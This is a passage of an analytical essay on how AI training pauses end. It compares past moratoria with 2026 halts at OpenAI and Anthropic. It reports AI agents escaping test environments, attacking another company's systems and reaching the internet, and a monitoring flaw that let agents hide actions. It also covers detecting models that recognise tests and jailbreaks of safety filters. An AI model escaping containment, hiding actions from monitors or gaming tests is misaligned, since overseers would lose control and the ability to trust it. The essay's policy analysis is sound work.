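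Strategic Command has a different interest, because it would have to rely on the weapons in a war. That makes its commander the most useful outside voice in the procedure, though most of the commander's technical advisers are retired laboratory or military staff, or have worked for large defence contractors. The reports for 2005 recorded a disagreement between the commander and the laboratory directors about the long-term need for testing, and another between the directors of Los Alamos and Livermore about whether their scientific tools were adequate. GAO's public report leaves out who took which side. The law at least ensured that the disagreements reached the President and Congress.

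GAO also found that NNSA's written instructions to the laboratories said the technical reports should not become "advocacy platforms" for particular upgrades, facilities or technologies, so the agency evidently thought they could. During a moratorium, a bureau on Niskanen's model would use its reports this way, describing problems serious enough to justify more funding but not a test. In 2006 NNSA was promoting a redesigned warhead that it could certify without testing, and proposing a new plutonium centre. But engineers who were sincerely worried about ageing weapons might have asked for the same things.

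The legal requirements also favour continuing the moratorium. A director who calls for a test must name it and explain why nothing else would do, but one who sees no need for a test has no equivalent case to make. Laboratory officials told GAO that they would first consider replacing or refurbishing components, retiring some weapons, or accepting exceptions to the military requirements. In an AI pause, the same burden of proof would fall on whoever said that training could restart, regardless of their funding.

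The Russian state news agency TASS reports in *US still has no technical need for explosive nuclear testing* that American government experts have regularly confirmed since 1996 that they see no technical need to test. Laboratories protecting their budgets would report the same thing as honest laboratories with good simulations. GAO's review can't show which is the case, because Congress had asked it to describe the procedure and it did not examine whether the technical conclusions were right.

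Statements from people with a reason to say the opposite are more informative, and there have been several since October 2025, when President Trump ordered the military to "start testing our Nuclear Weapons on an equal basis" with other countries. Lewis and Stein (2025) pointed out in *A Return to Nuclear Testing*, a podcast on arms control, that the Department of Energy does this work, and that nobody could tell whether he meant explosions or missile flights. In March 2026 his nominee to lead Strategic Command, Admiral Richard Correll, told senators that he supported the latest finding that the arsenal was safe and reliable (Military Times, *Nominee to head US nuclear forces sees no need for warhead tests*, 2026). Correll had little to gain from that answer, because the president who nominated him had ordered tests.

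Chris Wright, the Energy Secretary, said the same in May. TASS quotes him as telling a Senate committee that the laboratories and Strategic Command had again certified the stockpile, but that the President might have "other reasons" to test. *Wright* (Salem, 2026), published in an American trade publication, gives a similar account of the hearing. Brandon Williams, the head of NNSA, agreed with Wright on the technical point and added that the President had to weigh the geopolitical and political sides of testing. Williams's evidence counts for less on this question because he runs the programme. A few weeks earlier, when he presented NNSA's budget request to the House, he described the agency's role as greater than at any time since the Manhattan Project (Williams, 2026, *Testimony Statement of The Honorable Brandon M. Williams*).

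Those other reasons are already part of the debate. In August 2026 Christopher Yeaw, an assistant secretary of state, argued that suspected secret Chinese tests justified preparing to resume nuclear explosions, according to Defense Daily's *Yeaw Ties Nuclear Testing Concerns To Arms Control, Modernization*. Russia and China deny testing. An underground blast in Nevada on 30 September used only chemical explosives, and NNSA (2026) announced that its purpose was to improve the detection of small nuclear explosions elsewhere. Türkiye Gazetesi's *ABD'den nükleer test hamlesi!* reported that in October the US government had still not said clearly whether it would resume nuclear explosions.

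The US moratorium on nuclear testing has lasted 34 years, but the laboratories' interests are not needed to explain it. The United States has carried out 1,030 of the world's 2,056 nuclear tests, so it has more data than anyone else. Experts told Losey (*Experts*, 2025) that if it resumed testing, other countries would follow and have a chance to catch up. *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (The Korea Times, 2026) reports that the treaty has never come into force because nine of the 44 required countries have not ratified it, though the world has seen fewer than 12 tests in three decades.

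It is also unclear how much the laboratories would lose if testing resumed, since they ran the tests before 1992 and still keep staff ready to help with one. An AI preparation body that could expect work after the pause, such as testing each new model, would also have less to lose from an exit than one whose only job was to prepare for it. Members of Congress have their own reasons to protect the money. Defense Daily's *Energy Secretary Stresses Importance Of NNSS And Non-Explosive Tests* (2026) describes a representative from Nevada pressing Wright about unstable funding for projects at the test site in her state.

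The nuclear laboratories' task is to make testing unnecessary. If they do it well, the moratorium continues, so success has never threatened their funding. Safety researchers in an AI pause, by contrast, would have to show that training can safely resume, and doing that well would end their funding.

### Two bans that outlasted the science

Swiss voters approved a five-year moratorium on growing genetically modified crops in 2005. It still allowed field trials and imports of modified food and animal feed. Soon afterwards the Federal Council, the Swiss cabinet, launched NRP 59, a national research programme on the benefits and risks of such plants. The programme would be a preparation body in the terms used here. Its final report was due in mid-2012, but the moratorium would have expired in November 2010 without an extension.

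In May 2008 the cabinet decided to ask parliament for three more years so that the programme could finish "without political pressure", according to the Swiss Federal Council's *Extension of moratorium "For GMO-free agriculture"*. The research programme had become the official reason for prolonging the pause, without the scientists having to ask for it. The Swiss Federal Council's *GMO-free agriculture* records that research circles and some business organisations opposed the proposal, while all the cantons and all the farmers', consumer and environmental organisations supported it.

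NRP 59 reported in 2012 and found no health or environmental risks specific to genetically modified plants. Parliament kept the moratorium anyway, and has now extended it five times, to 2013, 2017, 2021, 2025 and 2030. Each time, it would have lapsed without a new vote.

The official reasons for extending the ban changed as the earlier ones ran out. In 2021 the National Council, the lower house, voted 144 to 27 to extend it for another four years and asked for a report on how modified and conventional crops could coexist, according to AgroPages' *National Council must report on coexistence and liability*. It also refused to exempt plants made with newer gene-editing methods. By 2025 a special law on those methods was still unfinished, and the cabinet wanted to avoid a legal vacuum if the ban ended before the law was ready, Swissinfo reported.

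The bill that year would have extended the ban by two years, but the government argued for five, and the National Council agreed by 153 votes to 42, according to Bluewin's *National Council wants to extend genetic engineering moratorium by five years*. Nobody in the upper house voted against. The head of the federal agricultural research body had publicly expressed frustration at the plan to extend the moratorium, according to another Swissinfo report.

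Whether this was a failure depends on what the moratorium was for. *Switzerland extends moratorium also for new genetic engineering*, published by Ohne Gentechnik, a group that promotes food without genetic engineering, cites a survey in which 79 percent of Swiss people supported an extension in 2021. The survey came from a platform financed by the seed companies Syngenta and Bayer, which would have preferred the opposite result. NRP 59 had answered a question about safety, while many voters seem to have objected for other reasons. If the moratorium had carried the two conditions that the Future of Life Institute proposed for superintelligence in 2025, scientific consensus and public support, the first would have been nearly met but not the second.

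The whaling moratorium went further, because its text promised a review. In 1982 the International Whaling Commission (IWC), the treaty body that sets catch limits, voted to reduce commercial catches to zero from 1986. It also committed to assess the whale stocks by 1990 at the latest and to consider other catch limits. According to a paper published by the United Nations, the wording implied that better knowledge might make it possible to allow some catches again.

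The IWC's Scientific Committee, with about 100 members, then spent more than eight years developing the Revised Management Procedure, a method for setting safe catches. It had learned from earlier failures that the data on whales would always be poor, so it designed a procedure that would still protect the stocks when the data were wrong. Under the procedure, nobody could hunt a population that had fallen below 54 percent of its natural size, and quotas would let populations grow to more than 70 percent. The committee missed the 1990 deadline but eventually backed the result unanimously.

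At its 1993 meeting in Kyoto, the commission declined to adopt the procedure. Philip Hammond, who chaired its scientific committee, resigned. "The reasons were nothing to do with science, they were political," he told The Independent (*Head of whaling body quits over 'political move'*). In his resignation letter, he asked why the commission had a scientific committee if it treated the committee's unanimous advice with contempt. Adopting the procedure would not by itself have ended the moratorium, since governments still had to agree on humane killing and on an observer scheme to stop whalers exceeding their quotas.

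*Politics and science in the whaling debate*, a reader's letter in the same newspaper, The Independent, defended the commission. It argued that there was no reason for a minority of whaling countries to prevail, and noted that nobody outside the committee had yet established that its computer simulations were right. The second point also applies to an AI pause, since a panel of specialists can be unanimous because the evidence is strong or because they all built the same model.

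The commission accepted the procedure soon afterwards, but the ban stayed. IWC's *Annual Report* (1999) explains that work on further matters, including the inspection and observer system, had to come first. Hansard (1995) records a British minister telling parliament that this work had made little progress, and it never produced an agreed scheme.

Several of the governments negotiating the scheme did not want it to succeed. The UK Government's *The International Whaling Commission* states that Britain opposes all whaling except limited hunting by indigenous peoples, a position that no finding about whale stocks could change. Wildlife and Countryside Link (2024), a coalition of British conservation groups, was still urging the government to reject any attempt to restart the talks. A country with this position can use a long list of unfinished conditions to keep a ban without having to defend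 it as permanent.

In response, Norway allowed its fleet to catch 296 minke whales in 1993, 160 of them commercially, and Japan left the IWC in 2019 and resumed commercial whaling. Governments that keep a pause after its stated conditions are met risk losing the countries that agreed to it because of those conditions.

Neither ban did much harm to the people who kept it in place. Swiss farmers mostly supported theirs, and shops could still sell imported products. Most IWC members had no whaling industry to lose. An AI pause would hold back a much larger industry, and the companies and investors waiting for it to end would put far more pressure on governments than Swiss plant scientists or Norwegian whalers could, so it seems less likely to continue out of habit. But some people oppose building superintelligence under any conditions, as some governments oppose whaling, and they could also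 use the exit conditions to prolong the pause.

### Reasons to finish early

None of these cases offers good evidence that a preparation body prolonged a pause to keep its funding. The Swiss researchers and the whaling scientists wanted their governments to act on the science, and the March of Dimes funded the work that made its original mission obsolete. Only the nuclear laboratories gave advice that matched their financial interest, and outside evidence suggests that the advice was sound. These cases give some reason to doubt the simple version of Niskanen's account, but the sample is small, and a body that quietly slowed its own research would leave little evidence of it.

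Preparation bodies also have reasons to want a pause to end. One is that the work can be a burden. Hammond had spent more than a third of his working time in the previous year on the committee's business, while also holding a job at a research unit in Cambridge. Experts who advise on an AI pause alongside their normal jobs would lose little income if the pause ended and would get their time back.

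The prospect of credit may also lead a body to certify readiness even though it would lose funding. Salk became famous because his vaccine worked and the country used it. In the threshold model, a body that loses 1 when the pause ends never certifies readiness. If it also gains 1 in reputation from a successful exit, its threshold for certifying falls from 1.00 to 0.91, close to the public's 0.90. Researchers may value a successful exit more than their next grant, particularly if they have secure university posts. Administrators with no discoveries to their name would have less of this motive.

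Funding can also run out while a pause continues. An annex to the IWC's *Report of the Scientific Committee* describes the committee discussing, during the whaling ban, how cuts to its meeting and research budget would limit the conservation problems it could consider. Sponsors may lose interest in a preparation body that has nothing to show after several years, so the body has an incentive to report progress even when it has made little. This would push it to certify too soon, or at least to make its interim reports more optimistic than the research justifies.

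Some members of a preparation body may also hope to work for AI companies, which hire safety researchers. A researcher who expects to join one has a personal interest in large training runs resuming. A single institute could therefore have administrators biased toward ending the pause late and researchers biased toward ending it early, and its official position might depend on which group wrote the report.

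Before relying on such a body, a decision-maker can ask what would happen to its budget and senior staff in the year after the pause ended, and who else could see whether its research had worked. A laboratory that had a contract to monitor the restarted training, and whose results a rival group had reproduced, would gain little from delay and have little chance of hiding it. A single-purpose institute with neither the contract nor the reproduced results would be in the position Niskanen described. Better funding arrangements would not have ended the Swiss or whaling bans, though, because the scientists there had already given their answer and the politicians who received it wanted something else.

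## When the party that wants to resume is the judge

In the nuclear, Swiss and whaling cases, the people who knew most about the evidence could only advise. In 2026 the AI companies OpenAI and Anthropic each halted some of their own training. Both wanted to resume, and each decided for itself when it could. The halts were short and covered only part of each company's work, but they are the first AI pauses to have ended.

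### OpenAI's largest training run

In July 2026 OpenAI's AI agents broke out of a security test and attacked another company's systems. OpenAI stopped using its most advanced models in its research clusters for any run that could execute code or use tools that reach the internet. It then reviewed the halted work item by item and decided what could safely resume. In August it found early evidence that Astra, a model it was preparing to release, might be able to carry out serious cyberattacks without human guidance.

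OpenAI's post *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) described two further halts. One was a two-week pause, apparently over by then, in reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for good results) on the latest models meant for release. In the other, still in force, OpenAI was holding back its largest planned reinforcement-learning run while it used smaller runs to study how the models behaved, check its safeguards and gather "more evidence of alignment", meaning that the models do what people intend.

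These were exit conditions, but OpenAI did not say how to measure them, so an outsider who had read them in full could not have told on 27 August whether OpenAI had met them. The company restarted the run the next day. It announced the restart on 1 September in *Path to Astra* (2026), saying it had acted "after the new safety and security requirements were put in place".

Some of those requirements were substantial. OpenAI tightened the isolation of programs written by its models and cut off more of its research work from the internet. It also installed detectors that inspect a model's internal activity as it works and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators. If the investigators find a likely breach of a critical security boundary, OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. This rule makes stopping the default,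 but only for single incidents. OpenAI described no equivalent for the decision to restart the whole run.

The safeguards also burden the company that has to judge them. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20 percent to the computation it covers, and the new security standards brought "great cost and delays to frontier research".

OpenAI published results from a test it had designed and run itself. It took the hardest tasks from the kind of test that had gone wrong in July and planted targets in the surrounding systems, to see whether a model would attack them instead of doing its task. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, tried to reach the targets in 56 percent of the tests when it ran without its usual safeguards, while Astra never did. This is a large improvement, though a model that recognised the trap would also have scored zero. The run OpenAI had just restarted was for future versions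 of Astra, which nobody could yet test.

OpenAI used outside testers to look for ways around its safeguards against customer misuse, but it named no outside body that had checked the training environment before the restart. According to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026), when the company paused some of the work on Astra, it also announced that it would eventually release the model. That left only the release date undecided, and OpenAI released Astra on 3 September.

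### Eleven days in September

Later that month, an OpenAI research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access, and the company paused training of its most capable models. Training resumed on 1 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), but OpenAI did not announce this until 23 October.

This time OpenAI had a better way to judge whether it was ready. It had teams of AI agents try to break out of its restricted research environments. The agents found previously unknown software flaws, escaped, moved between systems and reached the live internet. OpenAI repaired the weaknesses, improved its monitoring and shutdown systems, and then restarted. An outside team could in principle check the result by repeating the test, which it could not do with a general claim to have gathered more evidence.

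In a statement quoted in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, OpenAI claimed only that its tests had found no escape that was both trivially easy and hidden from its monitors. This does not rule out an escape that takes some effort, or one that the monitors would notice. The standard may be sensible, since perfect isolation is probably unattainable, but it makes safety depend heavily on the monitors.

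Two nonprofits that test AI systems, METR and Redwood Research, had examined OpenAI's monitoring from 21 July to 11 August. They found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from the monitors. They were assessing the system as it stood on or before 21 July, and OpenAI was expanding it as they worked, so the flaw may not have existed in September. OpenAI told them it had since patched every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the repairs.

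The terms of that review limited what the public could learn. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that each group sent one researcher, who worked under escort on OpenAI's premises and devices. OpenAI received a 61-page report, but the groups agreed to publish only a broad summary, from which the company could remove sensitive information. By the time the summary came out on 22 October, OpenAI had restarted training twice since the researchers left.

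Something similar had happened in the spring, when the UK's AI Security Institute took six hours to find a way around all the safeguards on an earlier OpenAI model, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026). OpenAI said it had dealt with the problem, but the institute could not properly test the final version. In both cases outsiders found a flaw and then had to rely on the company's claim to have fixed it, although the fix matters most to anyone deciding whether to resume.

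OpenAI has also held back when going ahead would have been easier. On 28 September, while training was still paused, it halted the release of an updated model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because its own researchers had raised concerns, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. As in the threshold model, when a judge is biased toward restarting early, its decision to stop is more informative than its decision to restart.

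### Anthropic's delay until January

Anthropic disclosed on 31 August that it had paused some of its riskier reinforcement-learning environments for several weeks and halted external cyber evaluations. Fortune (2026) reported that the company had also moved about 150 product engineers to security work and cut off most outgoing internet traffic from its computing clusters by default. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded a nonprofit that works on AI standards, told the magazine that the changes were a good first step, but that he wanted predictable and verifiable pacing across the industry, "not just ad hoc decisions to slow down".

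The company's next halt was more planned. On 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, revealed that Anthropic had delayed pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and usually the largest stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge body of text. According to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, Amodei wrote that no security incident, or credible concern about one, prompted the decision. Anthropic wanted time to protect the model's weights (the numbers that determine how it works) from theft and to improve its alignment.

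Anthropic raised the standards it requires before training a new generation of models. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that the company is moving more than 100 additional employees to safety projects and has set up highly restricted computing clusters. It has also found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. These figures show effort, since a company only pretending to slow down would be unlikely to spend so much, but they don't show how close Anthropic is to meeting its new standards. To judge that, an outsider would need to know how many serious flaws remain, or how long a skilled team of attackers would need to steal the model weights.

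Anthropic would extend the delay if necessary. Mint's *Why is Anthropic delaying its next AI model until 2027?* describes the test as whether the company is pleased with its progress on safety and security. Training starts in January unless Anthropic decides it is not satisfied, so the default favours resumption, and no one outside the company has to agree that its progress is sufficient.

Amodei rejects a general pause on AI development partly because he believes companies can build AI safely, and he promises that Anthropic "would stop" if it came to believe otherwise. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz, in his newsletter thezvi, finds no explanation of why Amodei thinks companies can do this safely or how Anthropic would discover that it was wrong. He supports Amodei's call for companies to publish risk assessments, but asks who would decide what goes into them and whether they are good enough.

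A promise to stop is most useful when the company has described beforehand what would make it stop. OpenAI's promise is weak on this point. On 6 September the company undertook to slow or stop its work "whenever we find that proceeding would pose an unacceptable safety risk", which lets it decide both what counts as "unacceptable" and whether the risk has reached that level.

The table sets out the four best-documented halts. The company both set the conditions and judged them in every case.

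| Halt | Length | Condition for restarting | What outsiders could check |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, reinforcement learning on models meant for release | Two weeks, in the summer | Stronger research environments and wider monitoring | One limited review of the older monitoring system, with a summary in October |
| OpenAI, largest reinforcement-learning run | Until 28 August | More evidence of alignment, then new safety and security requirements | OpenAI's own test results for Astra, published after the restart |
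| OpenAI, most capable models | 11 days, until 1 October | Repair of the flaws found by agents trying to escape | One flaw, in a widely used data-compression tool, which has a public record |
| Anthropic, pretraining of the next model | At least six weeks, until January | Higher standards of security and alignment, to Anthropic's satisfaction | Staff moves and counts of fixed flaws, as the company reports them |

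### Rivals, investors and the White House

Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks would be half of a three-month lead. OpenAI has been free to train its most capable models since 1 October, so it could use all of Anthropic's delay to catch up or pull ahead.

A company that is holding back its next model can see what it loses by waiting when its customers try a competitor's new one. When OpenAI released Astra, for example, its president, Greg Brockman, called the model a "generational leap" and welcomed reporters to "the AGI era", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can.

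Anthropic also has new shareholders to consider. It went public on 19 November, 11 days before Amodei's essay, and raised $81 billion, the most ever in an initial public offering. Its value reached $2 trillion on the first day and then settled at around $1.3 trillion, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. A 1% fall from there would cost shareholders $13 billion, so Anthropic has a large private stake in avoiding even a mild investor reaction to a longer delay.

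The listing also gives the public some protection. Shareholders can sue a listed company that misleads them about matters affecting its share price, which makes it riskier for Anthropic to announce a delay that isn't real. But they would find it much harder to prove that the company was not truly satisfied with its safety work.

Amodei also wrote of "costly delays" to Anthropic's product launches. Anthropic has paused the general release of new advanced models but has kept updating existing ones, and it decides for itself which changes count as updates.

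The US government does little to help the companies wait. In September President Trump vowed never to "stifle" AI, the Associated Press reported. His administration has promoted outside evaluation as a way to make AI safer without slowing it down. Also in September, several leading companies, including Anthropic, signed an agreement with him to police their own models, which leaves the judgement with them. A company that extends its own pause therefore can't expect the government to make its rivals wait. Public pressure may change this. Lotz notes that the balance of power in Washington is about to shift and that calls for new restrictions on AI are growing.

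### Why the companies act alone

Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay published in September, that a halt in 2023 would have achieved little because the models of the time were too simple for researchers to learn much from them about controlling dangerous ones. Current models can deceive, cheat and attack computer systems, so he now thinks even an extra year or two of research could greatly reduce the danger.

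He wants companies in democratic countries to agree on common safety standards and limits to the rate of progress, and he wants governments to seek a wider agreement that includes China. But he noted that some kinds of coordination between companies are "legally challenging" and need government support. Competition law is one likely obstacle, since rivals who agree to hold back their products can look like a cartel. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, similarly said in August that the whole field would have to coordinate on safety standards, but that OpenAI would act alone in the meantime.

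Amodei also believes that a careful company can lead others to follow its example. If Anthropic adopts a good practice and job candidates say it influenced their choice, rival companies tend to take an interest. This can spread a habit of pausing, but it may spread weak exit procedures just as easily. A rival that copies the January delay would also copy the rule that the company decides when it is satisfied.

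These arguments explain why a company might stop without waiting for anyone else, but not why it should decide alone when to restart. Anthropic could ask an outside body to certify that its new security standard is in place before pretraining begins, without a treaty or its rivals' agreement. The outside body would need access to secret work, and an unfavourable verdict could delay the company by months. OpenAI could have accepted the same arrangement in August.

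Amodei's own position comes close to letting the party that wants to resume be the judge. In September he defined pacing as taking enough time to make models safe and having third-party evaluators confirm it. Anthropic has since begun working with embedded evaluators. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) set out principles for a law on advanced AI, under which regulators could block internal training as well as commercial releases if the risks were unacceptable. He also wrote that nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies "as a complete solution". Until such a law exists, though, Anthropic is relying on the self-regulation he criticises.

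### When the funder lifts the pause

The United States has already let an agency that funds research lift a pause on that research. The pause applied to gain-of-function experiments, which make a virus more dangerous or more contagious to study how it might evolve. On 17 October 2014 the White House stopped new federal funding for such experiments on influenza and on the coronaviruses that cause SARS and MERS. This affected about twenty projects at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research. The NIH later allowed about half of them to continue.

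The government set out what had to happen during the pause, and outsiders did much of the work. The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a panel of outside experts, had to recommend a policy. Gryphon Scientific, a consulting firm, published a long analysis of the risks and benefits. The firm found too little information on human error in laboratories to estimate how often accidents would happen, so it compared modified viruses with natural ones. Only a small share of the experiments seemed likely to add greatly to the danger of a pandemic.

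In this respect the pause was much better than the AI companies' halts. But NIH funded the experiments, paid for the risk analysis and provided the advisory board's staff. An agency in that position can influence the result without changing any report, because it helps choose the questions, the contractor and the deadline.

In May 2016 the board recommended that the small group of experiments with serious risks get extra review before being funded. The White House turned this into guidance in January 2017 and told departments they could lift the pause once they had adopted a suitable review process. The Department of Health and Human Services, which includes NIH, published its process on 19 December 2017, and NIH lifted the pause the same day.

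The pause could therefore end once a procedure was in place, without anyone having to state that the experiments were safe. This condition was easy to check because anyone could read the new rules, but it moved the hard judgement into a process that was much less visible than the pause had been. NIH decided which proposals were risky enough to refer to the department's reviewers, and it made the final funding decision after receiving their advice. The reviewers worked in private, and in February 2019 the journal *Science* reported that they had approved two influenza projects without any public announcement.

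Few proposals reached them. In 2023 the Government Accountability Office found that the department had not made clear enough which research the rules covered. The low number could mean that few dangerous experiments existed, or that the funder rarely chose to classify one as dangerous.

One grant shows how much the choice mattered. In 2016, while the pause was in force, NIH let EcoHealth Alliance, an American nonprofit that worked with a laboratory in Wuhan, continue altering bat coronaviruses. The group had to stop and report if a modified virus grew more than ten times as well as the original. In 2021 NIH told Congress that one modified virus had made mice sicker than the original did and that EcoHealth had not reported this promptly, which the group disputed. NIH also said the viruses were too distantly related to the one behind COVID-19 to have caused the pandemic.

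The funder decided that the pause did not cover the work, set the limit and relied on the grant holder to report a breach. An AI company that monitors its own training run is in an even weaker position because it does all three jobs itself.

On 5 May 2025, President Trump ordered a halt to federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research until the government had written new rules. Stricter rules drawn up under President Biden were due to take effect the next day. Trump, who distrusted the agency, had in effect reopened a question that it had settled in 2017. If an AI company or a government institute ended a pause by a private procedure, a later government could reopen that decision too.

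### Biased judges and wrong decisions

The 2025 order is evidence that many people distrusted the decision to resume, but it doesn't show that the decision was wrong. That would take evidence that the experiments NIH allowed caused harm, or that an impartial judge with the same information would have kept the pause. Scientists and governments still disagree about how the COVID-19 pandemic began. NIH's conflict of interest is much easier to establish, because it follows from what NIH funded.

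The AI companies also have a clear stake in resuming, but that doesn't show that they restarted too soon, and for most of the halts there is no evidence either way. The exception is OpenAI's restart of its largest run, for which the company judged its new security requirements sufficient on 28 August. The September pause began 23 days later, after a research model had reached the internet, and OpenAI's agents then found several more ways out of isolation. The isolation measures were evidently weaker than the company had assumed in August.

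Even this does not show that the company's interests were to blame. Engineers with no stake in the result also miss configuration errors, and the harm seems to have been small. OpenAI might have restarted in August knowing that some weaknesses remained and trusting the monitors to catch any escape, which would have been defensible if the monitors worked.

One mistake isn't enough to tell bias from bad luck, but a long record might be. An unbiased judge should sometimes restart too early and sometimes wait longer than necessary, while a judge biased toward restarting early should keep making the first mistake. So far the record consists of a few halts at two companies, and it is lopsided for a reason other than bias. An escape may reveal that a company restarted too early, but nobody finds out when a company waits too long, because no one sees the training run that could safely have gone ahead.

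## Writing exit criteria that someone can check

In August 2026 OpenAI could restart its largest training run whenever it judged the evidence sufficient. A precise exit condition removes that discretion. Suppose the condition required an outside team to attack the training environment for 500 hours without escaping. A certifier who approved after 300 hours would have to explain why the other 200 were skipped. A certifier who refused after 500 would have to ask publicly for something the condition did not mention.

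Published criteria restrain a judge who tends to certify too late as well as one who tends to certify too early. The International Whaling Commission could keep adding requirements without openly breaking its promise, which was only to consider new catch limits. A government that doesn't mind criticism can still ignore a precise condition, but its critics can point to the condition it ignored.

### Accurate or easy to check

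Anyone drafting such conditions for an AI pause has little to copy. Finke reviewed nine treaties on weapons and the environment, including the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Paris Agreement, and found none that contains a condition for ending the whole treaty. Their exit clauses mostly cover a country that wants to leave while the treaty's goal is still unmet.

He looks for four qualities in a condition for relaxing a pause:

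- Accuracy means that the condition holds only if people have really dealt with the dangers, even when companies try to satisfy it on paper and other groups try to keep it unmet.
- Verifiability means that everyone can tell whether it has been met, from evidence that all the signatories trust.
- Preservation of sovereignty means that a state keeps enough freedom to act on its own changing view of the risk. Without this it may refuse to sign, or cheat.
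- Precedent means that a similar condition has worked in an earlier treaty.

Finke imagines an agreement between China and the members of NATO, whose governments fear AI about as much as governments feared nuclear war in the 1960s. For them, he ranks accuracy first, followed by sovereignty, verifiability and precedent. The grades in the table are his own judgements.

| Condition for relaxing the pause | Accuracy | Verifiability | Sovereignty | Precedent |
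|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| A fixed time limit | Low | High | Medium | High |
| A state withdraws after extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| No harmful AI incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| Creation of a single global AI project | Medium | High | Low | Low |
| Progress in safety research and in society's readiness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
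| Conditions to be written later | Not graded | Not graded | High | Medium |

No type of condition gets a high grade for both accuracy and verifiability. A date is the easiest condition to check, but it is unrelated to the state of safety research. Developers who expect the limit to lapse can use the term to gather data and plan a very large training run for the day after it ends, and Finke expects them to concentrate their lobbying on the renewal vote.

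Incident counts can be manipulated in both directions. Finke warns that someone who wants the pause to last could cause incidents deliberately, and a company that wants it to end could leave its own unreported. One public database lists 370 AI incidents in 2025 and attributes 211 of them to malicious actors, so a few staged ones would be hard to spot. A year with few incidents under the limits is also weak evidence about what would happen without them. If ending the pause requires a global AI project that a particular country must join, that country can prolong the pause by staying out.

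Direct tests of safety methods come closer to the real question, but the details of the test can decide the result. Finke describes a 2025 test of *Constitutional Classifiers*, Anthropic's filters for blocking harmful answers. Testers offered a reward spent a combined 3,000 hours trying to get past the filters, and none got harmful answers to all ten test questions. When the company opened a public challenge, several people succeeded within five days. An exit rule based on 3,000 hours of private testing would have ended a pause, while one based on a week of public attack would have continued it, though both rules are easy to check.

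A precise number can also be misleading. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (30 November 2026), by Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, proposes that companies demonstrate adequate safeguards before their models pass each set level of capability. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) ("OpenAI proposes limits and safeguards for superintelligence") explains that the levels would be based mainly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text, together with other tests. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and misses gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. A company could therefore make a model much more capable without reaching the next level. OpenAI's published figures also come from its own internal code, so outsiders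 can't verify them.

Finke recommends postponing the choice of conditions. The agreement would last five years, during which a new organisation, founded at the start, would draft the conditions. They would have to cover AI systems that escape control, catastrophic misuse, and catastrophic upheaval in society, and the signatories would have to accept them. If the signatories could not agree after five years, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. A country could leave earlier, after extraordinary events, with four months' notice. That is about as long as the fastest construction of a large AI data centre has taken so far, and a longer notice period could leave the signatories bound by the limits while an outside country overtook them.

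The model is the 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer, in which governments committed mainly to research. They agreed to binding limits two years later, in the Montreal Protocol. Because AI develops much faster than the ozone layer thins, Finke would impose the limits immediately and postpone only the conditions for lifting them.

Postponement lets the drafters learn how safety research goes under the limits, but it also lets governments tailor the conditions to their own industries. When a treaty is signed, nobody knows which company will be closest to passing a particular test five years later. By the end of the term, each government will know and can argue for the wording that suits its companies. A government that wanted to resume could also reject every draft and then reject the extension. The signatories could reduce these risks by putting a first set of conditions in the original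 text, which would apply unless they agreed on the organisation's replacement conditions.

### Safety cases as criteria

An authority can require the developer to argue that it is ready, instead of listing tests in advance. In a safety case, the developer makes a claim, such as that a training run will not harm anyone outside the company, then divides it into smaller claims and gives evidence for each. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the method to safety-critical industries and ties each argument to a given context, which limits what it can support. For example, a good case for training a model on a closed network does not justify connecting the model to the internet.

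In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, OpenAI proposed on 28 September 2026 that developers, including itself, should have structured safety documentation before they continue any reinforcement-learning run at the frontier. It was still pausing the training of its most capable models at the time. The company treats full safety cases as an "aspirational north star". It doubts that anyone can yet make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings behaviour that nobody designed.

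The argument has to cover three layers of protection. The developer must show that training does not reward bad behaviour, for example by finding and repairing exercises that a model can pass by cheating. It must show that the model can't get out, by having its own models repeatedly try to break the containment. And it must show that its monitors would catch known kinds of misbehaviour. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* adds that developers should record the models' actions in storage that nobody can alter afterwards, and should track whether models recognise when they are being tested. IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* ("OpenAI proposes safety principles for frontier AI training") reports that developers must also be able to trace every later use of a model that turns out to be misaligned, such as grading other models. The guidelines cover reinforcement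 learning but not the use of the finished model inside or outside the company.

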